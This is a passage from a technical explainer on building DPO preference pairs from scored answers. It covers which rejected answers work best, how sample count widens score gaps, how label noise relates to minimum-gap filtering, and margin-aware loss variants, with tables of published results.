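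Some scorers give separate scores for good and bad. In Chan, Gang and colleagues' *V2A-DPO* (2026), a classifier gives each soundtrack for a silent video three probabilities: good, medium and bad. Of five soundtracks, the one with the highest probability of being good becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the highest probability of being bad becomes the rejected answer. These two need not be the top and bottom of a single ranking. A soundtrack with probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 could even be highest for both good and bad, which would leave no pair. After filtering, 50,000 videos gave about 46,000 pairs.

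A developer can also select from all possible pairs instead of pairing only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. *Ada-RS* (2026) samples half its candidates with step-by-step reasoning on and half with it off, then uses the rewards to decide which pairs to accept. Because the pool contains both modes, training on the pairs can teach the policy when reasoning is worth the extra length.

### More samples give a wider gap

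Pairing the best answer with the worst makes the score gap equal to the highest score minus the lowest. This gap grows with the number of answers sampled, even though the policy stays the same.

Suppose that the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, and let z be a point on the scale, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The point lies within the range of n scores unless all n fall below it or all n fall above it. Adding up the probability of lying within the range over all z gives

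expected range = ∫ [ 1 − Φ(z)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(z))ⁿ ] dz,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a single score falls below z. The scores of the five translations have a standard deviation of about 0.06, which the last column uses to convert the result into a score gap.

| Samples per prompt | Expected range in standard deviations | Expected score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.22 |
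| 200 | 5.5 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 5.9 | 0.36 |

A fixed minimum gap therefore becomes less strict as the number of samples grows. In this example, a threshold of 0.05 would drop about 44% of the pairs when there are two samples and almost none when there are 200.

### Which rejected answer works best

Sampling more answers per prompt would be an easy way to improve DPO if wider score gaps made better pairs. Xiao and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on the base versions of both after some fine-tuning on conversations. They sampled between 5 and 200 answers per prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst.

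The extra samples did not reliably improve the win rate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 23.8% before DPO and 45.2% after DPO with five samples. It reached 46.9% with 20 samples, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 43.1% with 200. The instruction-tuned Mistral model improved slightly before declining, and neither base model improved consistently.

To find out why, the team drew 200 answers per prompt and marked seven positions on the reward scale: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below it. They took the answer closest to each. Seven positions allow 21 pairings, so they built 21 datasets for each of the four models and trained 84 policies.

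The best results mostly came from pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct this gave 48.18%, about 3 points more than the usual rule with five samples and 5 more than with 200. Close pairs did badly, with an answer at +2 standard deviations against one at +1 giving only 34.63%, although no pairing left a model worse than before DPO.

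Xiao and colleagues conclude that it is crucial to take the rejected answer from two standard deviations below the mean. Their follow-up with 400 samples per prompt supports a weaker claim. It covered 11 of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with these length-controlled win rates:

| Position of the rejected answer | Chosen: maximum | Chosen: +2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0% | 39.4% |
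| −2 | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| −1 | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| +1 | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| +2 | 28.4% | |

When the highest-scoring answer is the chosen one, any answer between −2 and the mean works almost equally well as the rejected one. Results are worse when the rejected answer is the worst one or is nearly as good as the chosen one.

The size of the gap cannot explain the result. In 400 normally distributed scores, the expected maximum and minimum lie about 3 standard deviations from the mean. Pairing the maximum with a score at −2 standard deviations therefore gives a gap of about 5 standard deviations, as does pairing a score at +2 with the minimum. Yet the first pairing gives 49.1% and the second 39.4%, so something about the minimum itself must be harmful.

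The team attributes this to overfitting to outliers. Consistent with that, pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers had the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked, but not the best win rate. They also argue mathematically that a wide reward gap saturates the loss and weakens the learning signal. This is less convincing, because the DPO loss contains the implicit margin, not the reward model's scores, so a wide score gap cannot saturate it directly. It could do so indirectly if the worst answers are also the easiest to tell apart from good ones. The worst of 400 answers may well be broken in some obvious way, and training the policy to avoid it would do little to reduce its ordinary mistakes.

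Small differences between cells deserve little weight, because a difference of half a point can arise by chance. The researchers also tried rejecting the answer closest to −4 standard deviations. Among 200 normally distributed rewards, almost none are that low, so the closest answer is nearly always the one with the lowest reward. The resulting dataset should be practically identical to the one built by rejecting the lowest-reward answer, yet the two gave 43.6% and 43.1%.

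### Best of n against the worst of five

Xiao and colleagues turned their finding into a rule, which is to sample n answers, choose the best of all n, and reject the worst of just five of them. A larger n then improves the chosen answer without making the rejected one more extreme.

They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the answer at −2 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, it averages about −1.2 and falls below −2 for only about one prompt in nine. This hardly matters, because the 400-sample results change little between −2 and the mean. With n = 200, the expected gap is 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 5.5 under the usual rule.

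Under the new rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. A different reward model, Skywork, gave the same pattern of improvement followed by a plateau. Scores on four academic benchmarks, including school mathematics, did not fall.

The rule's advantage depends on the baseline. With 400 samples, the team report a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 45.2% in their own run of the usual rule with five samples. But the developers of SimPO, a related training method, had already reported 48.2% for DPO with the same starting model and the usual five samples. The team's result is less than one point higher than that, with 80 times as many samples. The gap is larger on the plain win rate, 50.2% against 47.5%.

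### The case for the chosen answer

If the rejected answer can come from almost anywhere in the lower half of the distribution, its quality may matter little in general. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answer matters most.

Their theory starts from the distributions of the two columns. Suppose that for a given prompt the chosen answers come from a distribution w and the rejected answers, independently, from a distribution l. Among the pairs that contain two particular answers a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are w(a) l(b) to w(b) l(a). The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit margin equals the logarithm of these odds. One policy achieves this for all pairs at once:

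π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × ( w(y) / l(y) )^(1/β).

Training therefore favours answers that are more common in the chosen column than in the rejected one. If bad answers almost never appear in the chosen column, their ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is close to zero whether they are common or very common among the rejected answers, so making the rejected answers even worse changes little. Training does not directly affect the probability of good answers that appear in neither column.

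Pan and colleagues also infer that the policy can't be expected to write much better answers than the chosen ones. In their example, β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, so the formula reduces to π = w. But with β = 0.1, the value in their own experiments, the exponent is 10, and a type of answer that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected becomes about 1,000 times as likely relative to other answers. The optimum can therefore lie well beyond the average chosen answer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that this happens in practice: preference training can improve a model even when the chosen answers are weak, as long as the rejected ones are weaker.

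The independence assumption is also doubtful for data labelled by a scorer. When both answers come from the same pool and the scorer is deterministic, the higher-scoring answer is always chosen, so the reverse order never occurs, although the odds allow for it.

Pan and colleagues show that when the chosen answers stay fixed and the rejected ones are sampled from the current policy, the DPO gradient for small β is close to that of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, pushing down its own answers in proportion to how often it produces them has no net effect, so to a first approximation only the push towards the chosen answers remains. In their test, DPO and fine-tuning had similar length-controlled win rates, at 19.0% and 18.7% respectively on one set of prompts and 37.6% and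 35.8% on another.

For their main experiment, they collected five answers to each prompt from various models and existing datasets, and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of these answers, averaging the results of three runs for each pairing. The model's length-controlled win rate before DPO was 12.7%.

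| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On the UltraFeedback prompts, changing the chosen answer moved the result by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved it by at most 2.9, even though the rejected answers covered a wider span of the reward scale (5.3 units compared with 4.0).

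Improving the chosen answer while keeping the same rejected answer also widens the gap, so the team ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. With the gap held at about 3.5 units, raising the chosen answers' average reward from −5.2 to −3.0 added 8.7 points. With the chosen answers held fixed, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 units added only 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. "Quality" here always means a reward model's score, so the experiment shows which scores to aim for, but not whether the answers are truly better.

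### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies find that a better chosen answer helps, and that beyond a certain point a worse rejected answer adds little. In the table for 400 samples, when the chosen answer was the one with the highest score, moving the rejected answer from the mean score to two standard deviations below it gained less than 1 point. That is close to the 0.8 and 1.4 points that Pan and colleagues found for a wider gap.

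Pan and colleagues got their best results by using the worst answer in the pool as the rejected one, but Xiao and colleagues found that this lowered performance by about 7 points. Pool size probably explains much of the difference. The worst answer in a small pool is similar to the worst of five, which works well in both studies, but very different from the worst of 400.

The results for close pairs are harder to reconcile. Rejecting the second-best answer lowered performance by less than 3 points in Pan and colleagues' study, but rejecting an answer at +2 standard deviations lowered it by about 20 in Xiao and colleagues' study. The source of the candidates may explain the difference. In the first study, the chosen answers often came from other models, so the policy could improve by imitating them. In the second, both answers were among the policy's own highest-scoring ones, so raising the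 probability of one and lowering that of the other largely cancels out, leaving a small and noisy difference between two good answers. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, the claim that the rejected answer hardly matters applies mainly to pairs whose chosen answers come from outside the policy.

### Fresh pairs or a fixed dataset

As training changes the policy, candidates sampled earlier become less representative of its current outputs. *TANGOFLUX* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters for a text-to-audio model. TangoFlux turns random noise into sound step by step, so the probability of a clip is hard to compute. The DPO loss for such models replaces each log-ratio with how much lower the model's prediction error on that clip is than the reference model's.

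In each round the team drew 20,000 captions from a bank of 45,000. For each caption, they generated five clips and paired the two with the highest and lowest CLAP scores. They trained for eight passes over these pairs and used the resulting model to generate the next set. For comparison, they ran five rounds on one fixed set of pairs.

With the fixed set, the CLAP score peaked in the second round and by the fifth was lower than after the first. With fresh pairs, it rose until the fourth round. The team evaluated with a different version of CLAP from the one that labelled the pairs, but the two versions probably share many biases. A second measure, which compares the sound categories that an independent audio tagger assigns to the generated clips and to real recordings, is therefore more informative. On this measure, the model trained on fresh pairs improved throughout, while the one trained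 on the fixed set got worse.

The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of on-policy samples, however. Five rounds on the fixed set meant 40 passes over the same 20,000 pairs. The other model was trained on five different sets, which together would cover nearly all of the 45,000 captions. Some of the decline may have come from repetition, which new captions alone could have prevented.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced only the chosen answers. They trained one language model on an existing preference dataset. They trained a second from the same starting model, after replacing the chosen answers with the starting model's best samples according to a reward model. The second model won 52.7% of comparisons with the first. Another round, with chosen answers sampled from the second model, produced a third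 that won 52.1% of comparisons with the second and 58.6% with the first. The third model had also had more training than the others, so the new answers may not explain all of its improvement.

A small share of on-policy answers may be enough to improve results. Pan and colleagues took 10% of the prompts in a dataset with strong chosen answers and sampled eight new answers to each from the starting model. If the best of the eight scored higher than the existing chosen answer, it became the chosen answer and the old one became the rejected answer. Otherwise, the best new answer replaced the rejected one. The length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than from any change of rejected answer in their main experiment. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain, and with weaker chosen answers the improvement was only about 2 points.

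## What a score gap says about which answer is better

Every score gap is partly a real difference in quality and partly error. A developer who knew the typical size of each could use a simple model of random error to calculate how often the higher-scoring answer is better. The same model also shows how many correctly ordered pairs a minimum gap would remove along with the misordered ones.

### A model with normal errors

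Suppose that an answer has a true quality q and that the scorer gives it the score

s = q + e,

where e is a random error. Across the answers to a prompt, q and e each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all of these quantities are independent of one another.

Take two answers at random. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the difference in quality has a variance of 2. The score gap consists of that difference plus the difference between two errors, which gives it a variance of 4. Quality therefore accounts for half of the variance in the gap. When the gap is d, the expected difference in quality is d/2, and the true difference varies around this value with a variance of 1. The higher-scoring answer is better whenever the true difference is above zero, so

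P(correct order | gap d) = Φ(d/2).

The probability that the higher-scoring answer is better is 50% at a score gap d of 0, 69% at 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3. This is almost the same as the Bradley–Terry curve σ(0.85d), which gives 50%, 70%, 85% and 93% at those gaps.

The scores of the five translations from the earlier example had a standard deviation of about 0.06. If half of their variance was error, one unit in the model corresponds to about 0.042 on the metric's scale. Translation A then has a 55% chance of being better than B, which scored 0.01 lower, and a 96% chance of being better than E, which scored 0.15 lower. A pair whose scores differ by 0.05, the Slovene project's threshold, has a 72% chance of being in the correct order.

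### Fewer wrong pairs, and fewer right ones

A minimum gap t keeps the share 2(1 − Φ(t/2)) of all random pairs. Averaging Φ(d/2) over the gaps above t gives the share of the kept pairs that are in the correct order, (1 + Φ(t/2))/2. Out of 1,000 pairs, with rounding:

| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | In the correct order | In the wrong order | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 75% |
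| 1 | 617 | 522 | 95 | 85% |
| 2 | 317 | 292 | 25 | 92% |
| 3 | 134 | 129 | 4 | 97% |

The 25% rate of wrong labels without a filter is realistic. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found that 20% to 40% of preferences were noisy, whether they came from people or language models.

A higher minimum gap always raises the share of correct pairs but lowers their number, and each increase discards more correct pairs per wrong pair than the last. Raising the minimum from 0 to 1 removes 155 wrong pairs and 228 correct ones, or about 1.5 correct pairs for each wrong one. Raising it from 2 to 3 removes 21 wrong pairs and 163 correct ones, or about 8 for each.

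*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) helps to judge when discarding pairs to get cleaner labels is worthwhile. It assumes that labels are reversed at random, each with the same probability ε, and shows that a suitably corrected version of DPO then needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as it would with clean labels. By this measure, 1,000 pairs with 25% wrong labels are worth 250 clean ones. A minimum gap of 1 leaves 617 pairs, worth 295 clean ones; a gap of 2 leaves 317, worth 225; and a gap of 3 leaves 134, worth 116. The best minimum gap in the model is 0.86, which discards a third of the pairs and leaves the equivalent of 296 clean ones, a modest improvement on 250.

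This is only a rough guide, because the result is a theoretical bound for a simple class of policies and counts a pair with a tiny difference in quality as much as a pair with a large one. The calculation also assumes a fixed supply of pairs. If prompts and samples are cheap and training is expensive, a developer can collect more candidates to replace the discarded pairs, and the value of each pair matters more than their total value. The value per pair keeps rising with the minimum gap, from 0.25 of a clean pair with no filter to 0.87 at a minimum gap of 3.

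### Where the assumptions fail

Assuming equal variances for quality and error may overstate the scorer's accuracy. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the scorer orders random pairs correctly only 65% of the time, about the accuracy estimated earlier for MetricX on translations. Keeping the 32% of pairs with the widest gaps then raises accuracy to 77%, compared with 92% in the table.

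The model also has the same amount of error on every prompt, so it doesn't cover a scorer that is more erratic on some prompts than on others. Being too harsh on all answers to a prompt does no harm, because the harshness cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half. A gap of 2 then means a 99% chance of the correct order on the first half and 62% on the second. Erratic scores also produce wide gaps more often. A minimum gap of 2 keeps 21% of the pairs from the reliable half and 53% from the erratic half, so the erratic prompts grow from 50% of the data to 72%. Filtering within each prompt's own range of scores doesn't solve this problem, since a wide range can come from error as easily as from differences in quality.

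The errors in the two scores may also not be independent. An error shared by both answers cancels, which makes the gap more reliable than a model with independent errors predicts, but an error that always favours one kind of answer does not cancel. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, had a judge rate five answers from the model in training and one from a stronger teacher model in a single prompt, always with the teacher's answer last. Any position bias in the judge would shift every comparison with the teacher's answer in the same direction. Requiring a minimum gap does not remove this bias and may select the pairs in which it is largest.

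Finally, the model assumes that both answers come from equally good sources. If one source is better by μ on average and its answer scores d higher, the probability that its answer is better is Φ((d + μ)/2). With μ = 1, an answer from the weaker source that scores one unit higher has only a 50% chance of being better. Tsai and colleagues made the opposite adjustment. They accepted a gap of one rating point when the trained model's answer beat the teacher's, but required two when the teacher's answer won, because the teacher was also the judge and a judge of this kind tends to rate its own answers highly. Both considerations are reasonable, and without human ratings we can't tell which should take priority.

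### Why the top-scoring answer is overrated

A high score can come from high quality, a lucky error, or both. In the model, quality and error contribute equally on average, so an answer with score s has an expected quality of s/2. The highest of five scores averages 1.64, of which 0.82 is quality and 0.82 is error. The highest quality among the five answers averages 1.16, so selecting by score captures about 70% of the possible improvement. With 200 answers, the highest score averages 3.88, of which 1.94 is error.

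The lowest-scoring answer is likewise usually better than its score, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores is twice the difference in quality, however many answers the developer samples.

Φ(d/2) still holds when the best-scoring answer is paired with the worst, because the formula already takes the two scores into account and the selection uses only scores. The table no longer applies, since it is for random pairs. With five samples, about 86% of best-and-worst pairs have a gap of at least 2, compared with 32% of random pairs. Without any filter, about 92% of best-and-worst pairs are in the correct order.

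Selecting extreme scores makes the result depend on the tails of the scorer's error distribution, where the normal model is least reliable. Real scorers sometimes make gross errors, such as giving a high score to a fluent answer in the wrong language. If these errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, they account for a growing share of pairs as the gap widens, and the probability that the higher-scored answer is better can stop rising or even fall.

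In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) checked pairs of this kind, which a strong reward model had selected as having the largest gap for each prompt. A second reward model with similar benchmark results often rated the two answers as close. The researchers interpret such pairs as ambiguous. Some of this disagreement would occur even if the normal model were exactly right. When one scorer finds a gap of 3, a second scorer with independent errors of the same size should find an average gap of 1.5 and reverse the order in 19% of cases, although only 7% of the first scorer's labels at that gap are wrong.

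### Noise shrinks the learned preference, and selection inflates it

Wrong labels also change how strong a preference the policy learns. Deng and colleagues argue that random error makes the learned preference too weak, and that selecting pairs with wide score gaps strengthens it again. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with learned weights. DPO replaces this sum with its implicit reward, β times the log-ratio.

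Let u be the true reward difference between the better and the worse answer in a pair, and let z be an error with an average of zero. The better answer gets the label "chosen" with probability σ(u + z). The argument for shrinkage then goes as follows:

1. Without error, the better answer is chosen with probability σ(u), and training recovers the true weights.
2. With error, the probability is the average of σ(u + z) over the possible errors. For positive u the curve σ is flattening out, so an error in favour of the better answer raises the probability by less than an equal error against it lowers the probability.
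3. The average is therefore below σ(u). The labels look as though they came from a smaller reward difference, so the best-fitting weights are closer to zero than the true ones.

For example, let u be 2 and let z be +2 or −2 with equal probability. The better answer should be chosen 88% of the time, but it is chosen only 74% of the time, the average of σ(4) and σ(0). Training fits this share with a reward difference of 1.05, about half the true value. In the extreme case, where the error is far larger than the difference in quality, each answer is equally likely to be labelled better and the best-fitting weights are zero.

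Selecting pairs with a large u + z has the opposite effect, for two reasons. The curve σ is nearly flat at large values, so an error there seldom reverses a label. The errors in the selected pairs also tend to favour the chosen answer, for the same reason that top scores are too high. In the example, a threshold of 3 admits the pair only when z is +2. The better answer is then chosen 98% of the time, and training fits a reward difference of 4, twice the true value.

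Deng and colleagues conclude that selecting wide gaps can compensate for the shrinkage. They show that the two effects have opposite signs, but not that they cancel. In the example, using every pair gives half the true difference, and using only the pairs above the threshold gives twice the true difference. The right threshold depends on the size of the error, which a developer usually doesn't know.

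They also warn that the loss has no minimum when the data are perfectly separable, meaning that some set of weights ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one in every pair. Scaling up all of those weights by the same factor always lowers the loss further, so they consider regularisation or early stopping indispensable.

This warning matters more for scorer-labelled data than the shrinkage does. Their derivation treats labels as random draws, but when a deterministic scorer labels the pairs, the implicit margin has no upper limit. Wrong labels partly limit it, because similar pairs then push the margin in opposite directions. If the policy treats a group of similar pairs alike and 75% of them are in the correct order, the loss is lowest at an implicit margin of 1.1. At 97%, the share for a minimum gap of 3, it is lowest at 3.4. With β = 0.1, the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers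 differ by 11 in the first case and 34 in the second. A strict filter therefore makes the labels cleaner but also pushes the policy further from the reference model. In one of the team's experiments with selected pairs, models trained for two passes at β = 0.01 sometimes wrote repeated or chaotic text.

### Turning the gap into a target probability

A developer can keep every pair and weight each one by its score gap, instead of dropping close pairs. In the normal model, for example, the weight could be 2Φ(d/2) − 1, which is zero for a tie and close to 1 for a wide gap. With these weights, 1,000 pairs are worth 333 clean ones by the measure used earlier, compared with 296 under the best minimum gap and 250 with no filter.

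Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, build this idea into the loss. They convert the score gap into a target probability,

p = σ(γ × score gap),

and train the policy to match it:

loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

where m is the implicit margin. With p = 1 this is the ordinary DPO loss. With any smaller p the loss has a minimum, at m = γ × score gap, so the policy should prefer the chosen answer only as strongly as the scores justify. The weight of a pair in the gradient is p − σ(m). It is p − 0.5 at the first step and reaches zero when the policy matches the target.

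The constant γ converts the scorer's units into log-odds, and the team tuned it on validation data. For the five translations, if half of the variance is error, γ is about 20. The target is then 0.55 for A and B and 0.95 for A and E. Both pairs start with a weight of 0.5 in plain DPO, but here they start with 0.05 and 0.45.

The team compared this loss with DPO on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated each answer from 1 to 10. In SHP, the score of an answer was its net number of positive votes on Reddit. The results for the model Gemma-7B are on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10:

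| Training | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO on all pairs | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO with a minimum gap, best of three thresholds | 7.07 | 7.08 |
| Soft targets on all pairs | 7.53 | 7.23 |

On the Reddit votes, plain DPO made the model worse, while discarding close pairs or softening their targets made it better, as the theory predicts for noisy scores. On UltraFeedback, the advantage over plain DPO was only 0.13, which could easily be chance. Removing just the 6% of pairs with tied ratings changed the DPO result by more than that, from 7.40 to 6.93, even though tied ratings don't show which answer is better. The smaller Gemma-2B model showed the same contrast, with a gain of 0.44 over DPO on SHP and 0.01 on UltraFeedback.

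Other measurements fit the claim that soft targets prevent excessive margins. During the third pass over UltraFeedback, the DPO model's implicit margin on validation pairs rose sharply while its MT-Bench score fell. With soft targets, the margin stayed moderate and the score rose. On human preference data, the average discrepancy between predicted preference probabilities and actual labels was 0.20 with DPO and 0.10 with soft targets.

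*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's scores instead of its rankings. The paper proves that on sufficiently diverse data this is equivalent to reinforcement learning on the same reward model. Like soft targets, the method depends on score gaps that accurately reflect differences in answer quality. If the scorer overrates the top answer, that answer's target is too high, and any systematic bias in the scores carries over fully into the targets.

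### Smoothing every label by the same amount

When only the overall rate of wrong labels is known, a developer can apply the same correction to every pair. Label smoothing, or conservative DPO, replaces the target of 1 with 1 − ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

This loss is lowest when the margin m is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. It therefore limits the margin, but the limit is the same whether the pair's scores are close or far apart.

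Chowdhury and colleagues point out that smoothing doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels. If chance reverses a share ε of the labels, the average smoothed loss differs from the loss on clean labels. They propose a corrected loss that subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

loss = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over correct and reversed labels, the corrected loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean data, but its updates are more aggressive because the gradient weight is ε/(1 − 2ε) higher than in DPO. With ε = 0.4, the weight starts at 2.5 instead of 0.5. It also never falls to zero, however large the margin becomes, so the corrected loss does not protect against separable data.

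To test the corrected loss, the team used the film-review task from the original DPO paper, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a reward gap above 0.1, so that the labels started out clean, and then reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the corrected loss, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. DPO on the clean labels also reached 0.99. Plain DPO's score of 0.88 despite the reversed labels supports the view that purely random noise mostly slows learning. But the experiment suits the corrected loss unusually well, because the reversals were independent of the answers and the researchers knew their rate. A scorer's errors are concentrated in close pairs, and the developer doesn't know their rate.

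In other comparisons too, smoothing every label equally has brought little benefit. Kim and colleagues' models scored 7.12 on MT-Bench with both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, below plain DPO's 7.40. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Chowdhury and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B improved less with smoothing than with DPO, but more with the corrected loss than with DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a length-controlled win rate of 47.8% for the corrected loss and 46.8% for DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. However, the formula it gives for the corrected loss is the one for label smoothing, so it is unclear which of the two was run.

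*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is reversed. At a probability of 0.5 the pair's weight falls to zero, which filters out ambiguous pairs automatically. Above 0.5 the gradient can change direction, so that training favours the answer labelled as rejected. A score gap alone cannot justify this reversal, because in the standard model the higher-scoring answer is always at least as likely to be the better one. The method therefore needs other evidence that the scorer has the order wrong.

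### Requiring a larger margin

Another family of losses uses the gap to raise the margin that the policy has to reach. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) subtracts an offset Δ from the implicit margin:

loss = −log σ(m − Δ).

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives a general form in which the offset Δ equals a constant times an increasing function of the score gap. Setting Δ to zero reduces the method to DPO. The gradient weight is σ(Δ − m), which starts at 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 as the gap widens.

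Offsets and soft targets both make wide gaps count for more than narrow ones, but they treat the narrow ones very differently. For the translations, with γ = 20, an offset of 20 times the gap, and ε = 0.1 for the methods that use a fixed rate:

| Loss | First weight, A and B | First weight, A and E | Margin with the lowest loss, A and B | Margin with the lowest loss, A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
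| DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | no limit | no limit |
| DPO, minimum gap 0.05 | discarded | 0.5 | discarded | no limit |
| Label smoothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Corrected loss | 0.63 | 0.63 | no limit | no limit |
| Soft target | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Offset | 0.55 | 0.95 | no limit | no limit |

With an offset, the nearly random label on A and B counts slightly more than in plain DPO, and the loss still keeps falling however large the margin gets. The offset restores information about how strong a preference is, but it does not protect against label noise. If noise is the main concern, it is better to use the same scores to set soft targets.

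Sun and colleagues also vary the required margin from pair to pair, but they don't use the score gap. They set a larger margin for pairs that the policy already separates clearly and a smaller one for pairs that it barely separates. A penalty keeps the margins from drifting too far apart. Adding this to SimPO, which has a fixed margin and no reference model, raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.3% to 39.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 1 to 2 points for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Relying on the policy's confidence instead of the scorer's is risky, because if the policy has confidently learned a wrong ordering, a larger margin strengthens the mistake.

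### Why Direct Nash Optimization discards close pairs

Noise is the usual reason for a minimum gap. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) has another, which comes from its theory. The method trains in rounds and aims for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. In each round, the reward r of an answer is the probability that a judge prefers it to an answer sampled from the current policy. The theoretical loss has the same form as the one with soft targets, and the target for a pair is

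p = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This target requires exact win probabilities, which a developer cannot get from a judge's verdicts on a few samples. The practical version therefore uses the plain DPO loss, which is the same loss with p = 1. This is a good approximation only if the true target is close to 1.

Without scaling, the target is never near 1, because r lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible difference is therefore 1, and σ(1) is only 0.73. Rosset and colleagues address this by multiplying the rewards by a constant c. If they also multiply the coefficient of the KL penalty, which corresponds to β in DPO, by c, the ideal policy for the next round stays the same while the target becomes σ(c × difference). A sufficiently large c brings any target near 1, but with a larger coefficient the method needs more data to reach the same accuracy. For a target of 0.95, c has to be about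 6 when the difference in win probability is 0.5, and about 29 when it is 0.1. If the developer keeps only pairs with wide gaps, a moderate c is enough.

The filter in the experiments is looser than this argument suggests. GPT-4 Turbo rated answers on a six-point scale, and Rosset and colleagues accepted an answer as chosen only if it scored 5 or 6 and the rejected answer scored at least 2 points lower. They required a gap of only 1 point when the chosen answer came from the model in training. Tsai and colleagues, who re-implemented the method with two other models, point out that a wide gap on such a scale isn't a calibrated gap in r. The ratings are ordinal, so a two-point gap needn't represent the same difference everywhere on the scale.

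The same score gap can correspond to very different gaps in r, because r depends on what the policy currently writes. Suppose the chosen answer scores 5 and the rejected one scores 3. If nearly all of the policy's answers score 4, the chosen answer beats nearly all of them and the rejected one beats almost none, so the difference in r is close to 1. If nearly all of them score 6, both answers lose almost every time, so the difference is close to 0.

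In the re-implementation, the average rating of the Llama model's answers rose as training progressed, from 3.28 in the first round to 4.43 in the second. The rating scale may also have shifted, since the average rating of the teacher's answers fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over three rounds although the teacher had not changed. Each round used different prompts, which may explain part of that fall.

Neither team tested whether the approximation holds. In theory, a suitable β depends on how wide the gaps are, and Tsai and colleagues suggest checking this by varying β at a fixed minimum gap. They trained with β = 0.1 throughout, and Rosset and colleagues mostly used 0.1 or 0.05.

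## Choosing a minimum gap: more accurate labels against fewer pairs

The normal-error model gives a best value for the minimum gap only if the developer knows how much of the variation in the scores is error, and few do. Developers have instead picked a value after looking at the distribution of scores, or copied one from an earlier project. Some also add other rules, which remove different pairs.

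### Floors, ceilings and percentile cuts

In the five-translation example, a minimum gap of 0.05 removes four doubtful labels and also changes how hard training pushes each translation up or down. With all ten pairs, the first step of training pushes A up twice as hard as B. With the remaining six, the net pushes are +2 for A, +2 for B, +1 for C, −1 for D and −4 for E. The policy no longer learns that A is better than B, and it mostly learns to avoid E.

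A developer can combine the minimum gap with a limit on either score or on the gap itself:

| Rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Gap above 0.05 | A–D, A–E, B–D, B–E, C–E, D–E |
| Gap above 0.05, chosen score at least 0.80 | A–D, A–E, B–D, B–E, C–E |
| Gap above 0.05, rejected score at least 0.75 | A–D, B–D |
| Gap above 0.05 but no more than 0.12 | A–D, B–D, C–E, D–E |

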